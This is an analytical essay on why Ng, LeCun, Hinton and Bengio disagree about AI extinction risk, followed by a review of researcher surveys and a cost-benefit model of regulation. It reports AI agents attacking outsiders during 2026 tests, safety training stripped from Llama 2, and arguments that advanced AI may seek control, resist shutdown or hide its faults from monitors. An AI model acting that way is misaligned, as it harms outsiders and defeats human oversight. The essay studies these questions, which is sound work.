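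Ng asked the senators for some regulation of AI. He wanted safe medical devices, fair lending software, compulsory transparency for companies with many users, and more money for government agencies to work out which catastrophic risks were realistic. He thought rules should become stricter as a product reached more people, since a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. That approach works well for misinformation but badly for dangerous agents under test, which may have no users but can still do harm, as when agents attacked outsiders during tests in 2026.

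Ng was less dismissive of the risk from biological weapons. He compared an AI's advice on making one to its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which is easy to give and very hard to carry out. He also thought rich drug companies would use AI to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use it to design organisms, so those cures would serve as an early warning. This prediction can test his view, but the warning might come late, because a drug company has to take time to prove that a cure works, while a terrorist faces no such delay.

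Ng also listed those who could gain from fear. Large companies could use it to obtain licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, charities could raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals could earn speaking fees. In September 2026 he made the same case on Bloomberg TV, saying that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that his wording had "barely moved" since the Senate statement. Constantin also doubted that there was a campaign, writing that the posts that followed Coxon's resignation looked like people imitating one another.

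The evidence had changed more than Ng's wording had. In 2023 he supported his first estimate partly by saying that AI was already very good at avoiding accidental harm. The incidents of summer 2026 count against that. They bear much less on his third step, because breaking into a website is very far from killing everyone.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun makes a more technical argument. He thinks large language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that engineers will be able to make such AI safe when they do find a way to build it.

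He gave a simple mathematical version of the first part in a talk in March 2023. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the range of correct ones. If mistakes are independent and the model cannot recover from them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that such models could not become reliable without a major redesign.

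The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can carry on for much longer than the formula implies. According to Dong, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that recent incidents had involved AI systems planning over days or weeks. Such planning would be almost impossible if every small error were permanent.

LeCun's other reason is that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. In 2022, while he was at Meta, he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a design for a different kind of AI. It would contain a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system would compare possible actions and choose the one with the lowest total cost:

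total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail.

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup of coffee in 20 seconds by knocking someone over, or in 25 seconds by walking round them. If it loses 1 point for each second and 1,000 for hurting a person, it loses 1,020 points by the first route and 25 by the second, so it walks round. Engineers would fix the guardrails in advance, so the system could not learn to ignore them. In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire because of how they evolved, they said, and a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in.

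This is a serious proposal, but it shifts much of the difficulty to defining the guardrails. Manipulation, for example, is far harder to define than a collision. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the same Senate forum as Ng that nobody knows how to state human moral judgements formally. The robot also will not avoid an injury that its world model fails to predict. Most of the agents people worry about today are language models, which LeCun's design is meant to replace.

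LeCun's opinion did not change after he left Meta at the end of 2025. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applied his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the interview he was talking about the summer's incidents. He also called the warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Ng thinks the industry spreads such warnings for its own benefit, so the two best-known sceptics disagree about why anyone would give them.

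At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction because, he said, present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. Park's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction") reported his view that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. He also thinks no superhuman system will suddenly appear, because progress happens gradually in many fields.

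The exception is large because mathematics and programming are two of the skills AI research needs most, and people who fear rapid self-improvement expect it to begin there. LeCun may still be right that such a system would understand the physical world too poorly to run it, but his argument about present systems does not establish what later ones could do.

He also told the meeting that language models can be fine-tuned to withhold dangerous answers. Bengio had pointed out in 2023 that others could undo this training. They had stripped the safety protections from Llama 2, an open-weight model from LeCun's employer, for a few hundred dollars.

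LeCun still prefers regulating products to limiting research, as he did in 2023. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Aviation authorities have to certify a jet before it can carry passengers, so the comparison is compatible with requiring approval before AI is released. He opposed slowing down the research that comes before release, and the comparison doesn't support doing so.

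### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI long before he became known for that view. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect superhuman AI before 2070, and he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

By early 2023 he thought it might arrive much sooner, and he has given several reasons. Google's language models had begun to explain why jokes were funny, which he had regarded as a test of understanding. A model with about a trillion connections also knew far more than any person, although a human brain has about 100 trillion, so he suspected that the models had a better way of learning.

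He had also been trying to design computers that worked more like brains and used less power, which led him to notice an advantage of ordinary digital ones. Identical copies of a model can each be trained on different material, then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. If 1,000 copies are trained on 1,000 different books, every copy can benefit from all of them. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is far slower.

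This is a good argument that digital systems could overtake people, but it does not show that they would escape human control. Hinton's argument for that relies on subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system adopts to reach the goal it was given. A system can do almost any task better if it has more control and nobody switches it off. According to Ma, Hinton illustrated the danger in September 2026 with an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide. In his example, a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

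Ng used nearly the same example in 2023 and made the same point about intelligence. He thought disaster was very unlikely because AI already understood that people do not want to die. Hinton thinks that understanding is not enough. He argued that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, and that a much cleverer one might often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether AI that understands human wishes will act on them.

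Hinton joined Google in 2013, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). He left in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. Since then he has given many estimates of the risk, for different periods and outcomes.

| Date | Outcome | Hinton's estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | About 10% | Not stated |
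| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20% | 20 years |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10% "not unreasonable" | 10 years |
| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 10% to 20% | Coming decades |

The first figure comes from 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), and the second from dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of a conference session. Dong reported Hinton's September answer to the BBC, which had asked whether the chance was above 10%. The last figure comes from Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

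Hinton's September 2026 estimate is more alarming than his July 2025 one, even though the figure fell from 20% to 10%. The July estimate was for catastrophic harm over 20 years, and the September estimate was for the death of everyone over 10 years. If the risk is the same every year, these come to about 1.1% and 1.0% a year, which is almost the same, but catastrophic harm could mean much less than the death of everyone.

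Such comparisons imply more precision than Hinton claims for the figures. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that the number had no basis in science, Hinton replied that he wanted to convey a serious risk, and said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that Hinton's number did not come from data, but neither did Ng's.

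Hinton has changed his estimate of when the danger might arrive more than his percentages. According to Xiao's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Hinton"), he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less. The 30-to-50-year estimate is close to the forecast for human-level AI that Ng still gave in April 2023. Both men had seen the same new models by then, but only Hinton abandoned his forecast.

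Hinton's proposals have become more specific too. In 2023 he called a pause unrealistic and asked for more work on safety. By October 2026 he wanted an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to gather evidence that it was safe and submit that evidence for independent assessment. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) ("Hinton's latest interview") adds that he thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare, and that he does not believe AI development can or should stop.

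He has compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. This comparison fits his proposals better than the bus one, because refusing to board a bus ends the journey. It is harder to reconcile with the 2025 statement he signed, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November 2026 he said that people might have been "better off never developing" AI, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*. That is a judgement about the past, so it is consistent with wanting development to continue under supervision.

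### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio changed his mind more completely than Hinton. In 2015 he told *Popular Science* that the fear of AI was out of all proportion to reality, and that researchers were far from building a machine as intelligent as a mouse. He cared about the social effects of AI and helped write the 2018 Montréal Declaration on its responsible development, but he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

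ChatGPT led him to change that forecast. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or decades. He has since said that he should have taken the danger seriously earlier, but had wanted to feel good about his work. He also said that he began to worry about whether his grandson would have a future. This unusually frank account suggests that evidence was only part of the reason he had been calm before. A critic could reply that concern for a grandchild could bias a person towards alarm.

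His view changed gradually. In his spring 2023 post about the pause letter, he was mainly worried about manipulation and the power of a few companies. By the Senate forum in December, he was warning that a loss of control could "jeopardize all of humanity". He did not give a probability, but wrote that, according to all the academic work he knew of, catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

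Bengio and Ng submitted their statements to the same forum on the same day, and they differed most over who should bear the burden of proof. Ng thought nobody could prove AI would not kill everyone, any more than he could prove radio waves would not attract murderous aliens. Bengio wanted regulators to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer had shown otherwise, as they do with a new drug.

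Bengio asked for "appropriate scientific evidence" that a system was sufficiently safe, and admitted that safety might never be perfect. Ng's objection would be decisive only against a demand for absolute proof. The harder problem is that Bengio wanted developers to provide this evidence before full training as well as before release. Before full training, the finished model would not yet exist, a difficulty that the early drafts of SB 1047 also raised.

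His other proposals included a register of very large models, an off-switch that a regulator could trigger, and a requirement that companies get a regulator's approval before publishing a powerful model's weights. He also wanted governments to fund several non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its AI, the others could help defend against it. Critics of regulation often warn that it concentrates power, and Bengio shared that worry and took it into account in his proposals.

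Bengio also wrote in the statement that he, Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, all expected AI to match or surpass people at most knowledge work within a few years to a few decades. If he described LeCun's view correctly, the three disagreed mainly about whether people could control such a system, and much less about when it would arrive.

By late 2026 Bengio was telling CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers." He had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and the October 2026 letter that asked for an international body on containment. According to Dong, he also wanted more research on monitoring AI systems' actions, written reasoning and internal activity.

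His main technical proposal is "Scientist AI", which his non-profit LawZero is developing. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely claims are to be true. It could, for example, check other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a limit, such as one in 100,000.

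Bengio's design is closer to LeCun's than their public quarrel suggests. Both men want a component that predicts the consequences of an action and a rule that stops the harmful ones. LeCun would build this safeguard into the agent, while Bengio would keep it separate and give it no goals of its own. Bengio also thinks that nobody has yet shown such a safeguard to work on a very capable system, so he wants legal limits in the meantime. LeCun is confident that engineers will make one work as they go along.

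### What might explain the stability

Critics on both sides often attribute an opponent's opinion to money. One way to test this is to check whether each man's opinion changed when he changed employer.

| Researcher | Change of employer | Opinion on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Left Baidu in 2017 for his own ventures | Dismissed the risk before and after |
| LeCun | Left Meta at the end of 2025 for AMI Labs | Dismissed the risk before and after |
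| Hinton | Left Google in May 2023 | Became alarmed shortly before leaving |
| Bengio | Stayed at the Université de Montréal; founded LawZero in 2025 | Became alarmed in 2023, without moving |

None of these researchers changed his opinion after changing jobs. Hinton's alarm led him to leave Google, and Bengio founded LawZero two years after he began to warn people. LeCun kept his opinion even after he no longer had Meta's models to defend.

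The test is only partial, because a new job can bring a similar interest. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that AMI Labs builds world models for industry. The company would therefore benefit if customers came to believe that language models were a dead end. But LeCun published that argument in 2022, well before he had a company that could benefit from it. Ng's venture fund starts businesses that use AI, and heavy rules on models could make their tools scarcer or more expensive. He has had some such interest in every job since 2015, so we can learn little about him from this test.

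A researcher can evidently reach the sceptics' conclusion without running an AI company. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Cerf (2026) notes in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that Jordan was already objecting to the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019 because he thought it would cause hysteria.

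A commitment to open research might explain more. LeCun and Ng have both defended open-source AI for years, and a law that restricted dangerous models would probably restrict some open ones. Someone who values openness highly therefore has a reason to doubt the evidence for such a law. But Bengio had the same commitment, and by December 2023 he wanted a regulator to be able to stop a company from publishing a powerful model. So the commitment may make people slower to accept that a model is dangerous, but it does not prevent them from accepting it.

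People also find it hard to abandon an opinion they are famous for. This may help explain why all four have held steady since 2023, when reporters began to ask them about extinction regularly. It is a poor explanation of why Hinton and Bengio called neural networks a threat to humanity that year, since they had spent their careers on the technology and had good reason not to. Now that they have said it publicly, they would find it about as embarrassing to turn back as LeCun or Ng would to join them.

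The best explanation is that each man had a technical forecast and changed his mind only if he thought events had refuted it. Hinton and Bengio had been calm mainly because they expected human-level AI to take a long time. When language models improved faster than they expected, they had little else to reassure them. LeCun was confident because he believed that language models lack something essential and that whatever replaces them will have guardrails. Better language models do not obviously refute that. Ng's estimate depended on three separate steps, so he could revise one substantially and still get a tiny number.

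This also makes it hard to say what would change their minds now. LeCun can treat each new ability as an exception, as he does with mathematics and software, and Bengio can suspect that a well-behaved model has learned to hide its faults. Either response may be right, but a researcher who can fit any result to his view will look equally steady whether he is right or wrong. Bengio at least wrote that he would like somebody to convince him his fears are mistaken, and had collected the best arguments against them. Ng's early warning about drug discovery is more useful, because he named in advance something that other people could observe.

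### The limits of four cases

These four are among the best-known people in the field, partly because they disagree so clearly. A researcher who quietly lowered his estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% would not have made the news. Reporters also tend to ask a famous optimist or pessimist for the opinion he is famous for, which makes him look more consistent than he may be in private.

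The four also did not form their opinions separately. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have known one another for decades and shared a prize for related work. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same models, and each knew what the other thought, so their changes of mind are not two independent pieces of evidence for the same danger.

Two of the four changed their minds, and both became more concerned. Even if the four were a random sample of AI researchers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of researchers who had changed their minds would run from about 7% to 93%.

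## What surveys show about the rest of the field

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng are four people in a large field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified about 165,000 people who had written or co-written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Surveys reach many more of these researchers than reporters do, but most of those invited don't respond, and the answers of those who do depend heavily on the question.

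### A reported majority for slowing down

The newest result suggests that many researchers are uneasy about the pace of development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The article's summary does not name the study or give its sample size, selection method or exact questions.

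Any of these details could change what the result means. A majority of 2,000 randomly chosen authors would be stronger evidence of opinion across the field than a majority of 60 people at a safety workshop, where that result would be expected. "Slowing or stopping" also groups Amodei with people who want every frontier laboratory to close. And a researcher can favour a slowdown without wanting a law to impose it.

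Polls of the American public show how much wording can matter. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 that each worded the question differently. The share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Some of that spread may come from timing or sampling. Still, "more than half" of researchers could mean that they are as cautious as the public or much less so.

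Signature counts are a poor substitute for a survey. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company on the July 2026 employee statement with its staff count on LinkedIn. By his figures, which appear in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day, or about 4% of the three companies' combined staff. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, since some may have feared for their careers or not yet heard of the statement. Zvi also noted that a larger share of the best-known employees had signed, so the list probably overrepresents them.

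### Tools and agents: Field's two clusters

Field, whose paper gave the extreme estimates of 99% and zero, used a survey to study which beliefs go together. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

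Beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can simply turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and they tend to want AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

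These are only tendencies, and many people could hold mixed views. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that minimum one belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

The table gives average ratings for the three main professional groups.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
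| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

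The groups almost agree that self-preservation drives will emerge. They differ much more on whether people could still switch off a system with such drives, and on whether the danger is overstated. LeCun and Bengio disagreed in much the same way over whether engineers could contain the agents of 2026.

Many respondents took the risk of catastrophe seriously but also thought that others exaggerated it. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views by thinking, for example, that an estimate of 10% is far too high but that a 1% risk is still worth some effort.

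Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's argument that a system with almost any goal will benefit from more control. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with only 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The people who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the safety terms, and Field concludes that any attempt to persuade them should start by explaining those concepts better.

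That conclusion holds only if learning about the concepts makes people worry. The worry could easily come first, since worried researchers have more reason to read about alignment. LeCun knows the argument about subgoals well enough to have published an article against it. A sceptic could also argue that worry comes from gaps in knowledge, because the safety researchers in the sample knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods.

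The survey also included very few safety researchers, about ten of its 111 respondents (9.3%). Every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. The largest gaps in the table, between 1.6 and 2 points, are too wide for one person to explain. But most of these safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, the one Field belonged to, so they may have read the same material as well as shared the same opinions.

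### What researchers say worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, from about 4.3% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

Most earlier surveys had asked researchers for predictions. The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. It received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows a selection.

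| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

About 110 people gave existential risk as their main worry, and about 150 wrote about alignment and control. Some answers may have counted in both categories, so together they come to 7% at most. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI researchers in mid-2024 were preoccupied with extinction. But bias and privacy were not common answers either, and no single worry dominated, so the results give the present-harms critics less support than they might seem to.

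The answers don't fully support O'Donovan and colleagues' inference that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. One person in the "malicious use" category said that rogue superintelligence was no concern, but the category would presumably also include someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic, which is a fear of catastrophe, though perhaps not of extinction. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers worry about catastrophic risk as a whole.

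Academic habits may also have kept the number down, since 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because it had promised too much. A person trained to avoid predictions may hesitate to write "extinction" in an empty box but might still give a figure if a survey asked for one.

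The same researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. But both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers can evidently expect serious harm and still think the technology worthwhile. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the 2,352 AI scientists in another survey, by Bao and colleagues, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

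The UCL team thought public debate had misrepresented the field. Tech Brew (2025) quoted its complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views. The survey supports this complaint on the question of what researchers worry about most. Hinton and Bengio give extinction far more prominence than most of their colleagues do, and so do LeCun and Ng, by spending much of their public time denying the risk.

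### The older survey and its critics

A much more alarming figure comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI. Katja Grace, who has led four rounds of the survey since 2016, explains its purpose and answers its critics in the group's *FAQ*. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. To keep the survey short, it gave different people different questions, so only some answered those about extinction.

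One of those questions asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more. That figure became one of the most quoted in the debate.

Many critics objected to how the questions were framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it.

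Dietterich particularly disliked questions that told people to assume somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would cause a disaster if it did. The researcher's overall estimate of the chance of a disaster from such a machine is then 5%, and a headline that reports the 10% figure without the assumption doubles it. The extinction question quoted above did not contain that assumption, so the objection affects some results much more than others.

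O'Donovan and colleagues objected more fundamentally that the survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities concealed how uncertain they were. They also pointed out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where they are thought to do most good, and which pays for much of the research on AI risk. These ties are a good reason to examine the questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers, because the respondents were ordinary AI authors and anyone can read the questions.

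Grace replied that misunderstandings had made the survey look less robust and credible than it was, and accepted that a terse account of the 2022 round might be partly to blame. Her team had paid participants about $50 each to give people with no special interest in the subject a reason to answer. The 2023 round also added four conferences and journals to the original two, and respondents from both sets had similar opinions, which is evidence against the idea that the result depended on one unusual part of the field.

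Paying respondents does not bring in people who, like Dietterich, refuse on principle. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 100 might be very worried about extinction. If 40% of the worried researchers answered a survey and 10% of the others did, 40 of the 130 respondents would be worried. That is 31%, although the true share is 10%. Nobody knows whether the real response rates differed this much. The UCL survey had an even lower response rate, and any skew in its sample would be just as hard to detect.

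The 2023 results also show how much the wording matters. Some participants received a version of the extinction question that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10%, twice that for the general question, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way.

The forecasts of progress depended even more on how the question was worded. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it put a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation at 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, yet they are 69 years apart. The 2047 forecast was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey, so researchers' views may have changed again since 2023.

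### How 3% and 5% can describe the same field

Differences between the survey questions explain most of the apparent conflict between the two extinction figures, one of which suggests that hardly anyone worries and the other that half the field sees a real danger. The third row of the table comes from a 2026 meeting of specialists in existential risk.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated or named | Result |
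|---|---|---|---|
| 3,718 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worried them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Some of 2,778 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | The chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 59 attendees of an existential-risk summit | February 2026 | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

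Two surveys of the same researchers can both be accurate even if the median estimate of the chance of extinction is about 5% and very few name extinction as their main worry. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers put the chance at 5% or more, which makes the median about 5%, and a second survey asks all 100 what worries them most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may also be almost certain that AI will spread false news, and may already have seen it do so, and would therefore answer "misinformation". If 47 of the 50 have some other worry that feels closer or more certain, and nobody in the other half names extinction, only three of the 100 will name it.

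Even so, a 5% chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths (in the earlier notation, p₀, the probability of catastrophe, times L, the loss). Someone who worried in proportion to that product would put extinction far above misinformation. So either most researchers don't worry in that way, or many of them gave 5% without really believing it. A person with no firm opinion who has to type a number may choose a small round one. The question also covered disempowerment, which could be less terrible than death. And the two surveys had different respondents, so putting both questions to the same people would be a much better test.

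The summit's median of 25% is five times the 2023 median, and its mean was 34%. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in work on existential risk and AI safety. Most people who attend such a summit already think the danger is serious, so the figure mainly reflects the views of committed specialists. It also includes only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly. The published description of the question does not say that AI has to be the cause, so some of the 25% may reflect the risk of nuclear war or pandemics.

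More than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys, so a real change of opinion may explain some of the difference, but it shouldn't be taken to explain all of it. The attendees' views deserve some weight because they had thought about the question far longer than a typical conference author. But many of them chose their careers because of it, which is also a problem with the safety researchers in Field's sample.

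Almost all of this evidence is old by the field's standards. Tech Brew noted that the UCL team did its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both large surveys came well before AI agents attacked outsiders in 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that it is now very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". That suggests researchers' forecasts may change a great deal while the worries they report stay the same.

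### How many want legal limits?

There is fairly good evidence that AI experts want more regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 of them and compared their views with those of the American public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation, although the experts were much more optimistic about AI. But the United States has no federal law on frontier models, so an expert who wants more regulation could want anything from a requirement that companies publish their safety tests to a ban on superintelligence.

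Researchers have favoured more attention to safety for years. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, 68% thought that AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority. Respondents also placed high trust in international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and relatively little in the armed forces of the countries where they worked. These results make it less surprising that hundreds of scientists asked for an international body on containment in October 2026. They do not show that most researchers want such a body to have legal powers, because giving safety a higher priority could just mean more grants for safety research.

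The UCL survey came closer to the question of pace. About four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured pushing ahead, Tech Brew reported. This result can't be compared directly with the majority who wanted to slow down or stop in November 2026, because the questions were too different. Someone can think that companies should not go at top speed and still be content with their present speed, so the 2024 statement was easier to agree with. If the two surveys reached comparable groups, support for a slowdown probably grew by more than the difference between the two figures, but nothing published about the newer sample shows that the groups were comparable.

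A survey of 475 AAAI members has a similar limitation. Of the respondents, 77% prioritised AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. Nearly any engineer, including LeCun, could agree with that cautious-sounding priority. In the same survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Someone who gave both answers might want careful products and see no need for a law on frontier models.

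The UCL team asked about few specific rules, but one concerned training data. Academics were even more likely than the British public to say that companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work. Among people in the AI industry, 25% would let companies train on anything publicly available, compared with 20% of the public. Gebru and her colleagues had called for a similar permission rule in 2023. Researchers can therefore have reasons unrelated to catastrophe for supporting a rule that would cost AI companies a great deal.

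In the UCL sample, 4% of respondents wrote that regulation was their main worry. Even they are hard to count for either side, because the category included people who feared too little regulation, too much, or the wrong kind. One respondent worried about "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions", which either an opponent of SB 1047 or a supporter disappointed by the amendments could have written.

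None of these figures measures how many researchers would support compulsory testing, liability for a modified model or approval before release. To find out, pollsters would have to describe each duty, its penalty and the developers it covers, then ask the same people whether they support it and how likely they think a catastrophe is with and without that duty. Li and Bengio disagreed about SB 1047 but later supported similar disclosure laws, so support would probably vary a good deal from one duty to the next, even among people with the same estimate of the risk.

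## What drives the disagreement over legal limits

Researchers sometimes support the same law despite disagreeing about the danger of AI, and those who agree about the danger can still disagree about a law. Their estimates of the risk of extinction therefore can't be the whole explanation. Other proposed explanations are the standard of proof they require, the effects they expect a law to have, their financial interests and the people they associate with.

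### A model of expected losses

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without a given law, r the share of that risk the law removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the law's cost. The law pays if

p × r × L > C.

This is the earlier test, with the reduction in risk, p₀ − p₁, written as p × r. Writing it this way separates disagreements about the danger (p) from disagreements about the law (r and C).

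Ng's estimate of the risk of human extinction, one in 10 million per century, is about one in 100 million per decade, while Hinton has called 10% over ten years "not unreasonable". The table applies both estimates to a world of 8.2 billion people and a very weak law that removes only 1% of the risk.

| Per decade | Ng's estimate | Hinton's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
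| Expected deaths without the law | 82 | 820 million |
| Expected lives saved if r is 1% | 0.82 | 8.2 million |
| Value at $10 million a life | $8.2 million | $82 trillion |

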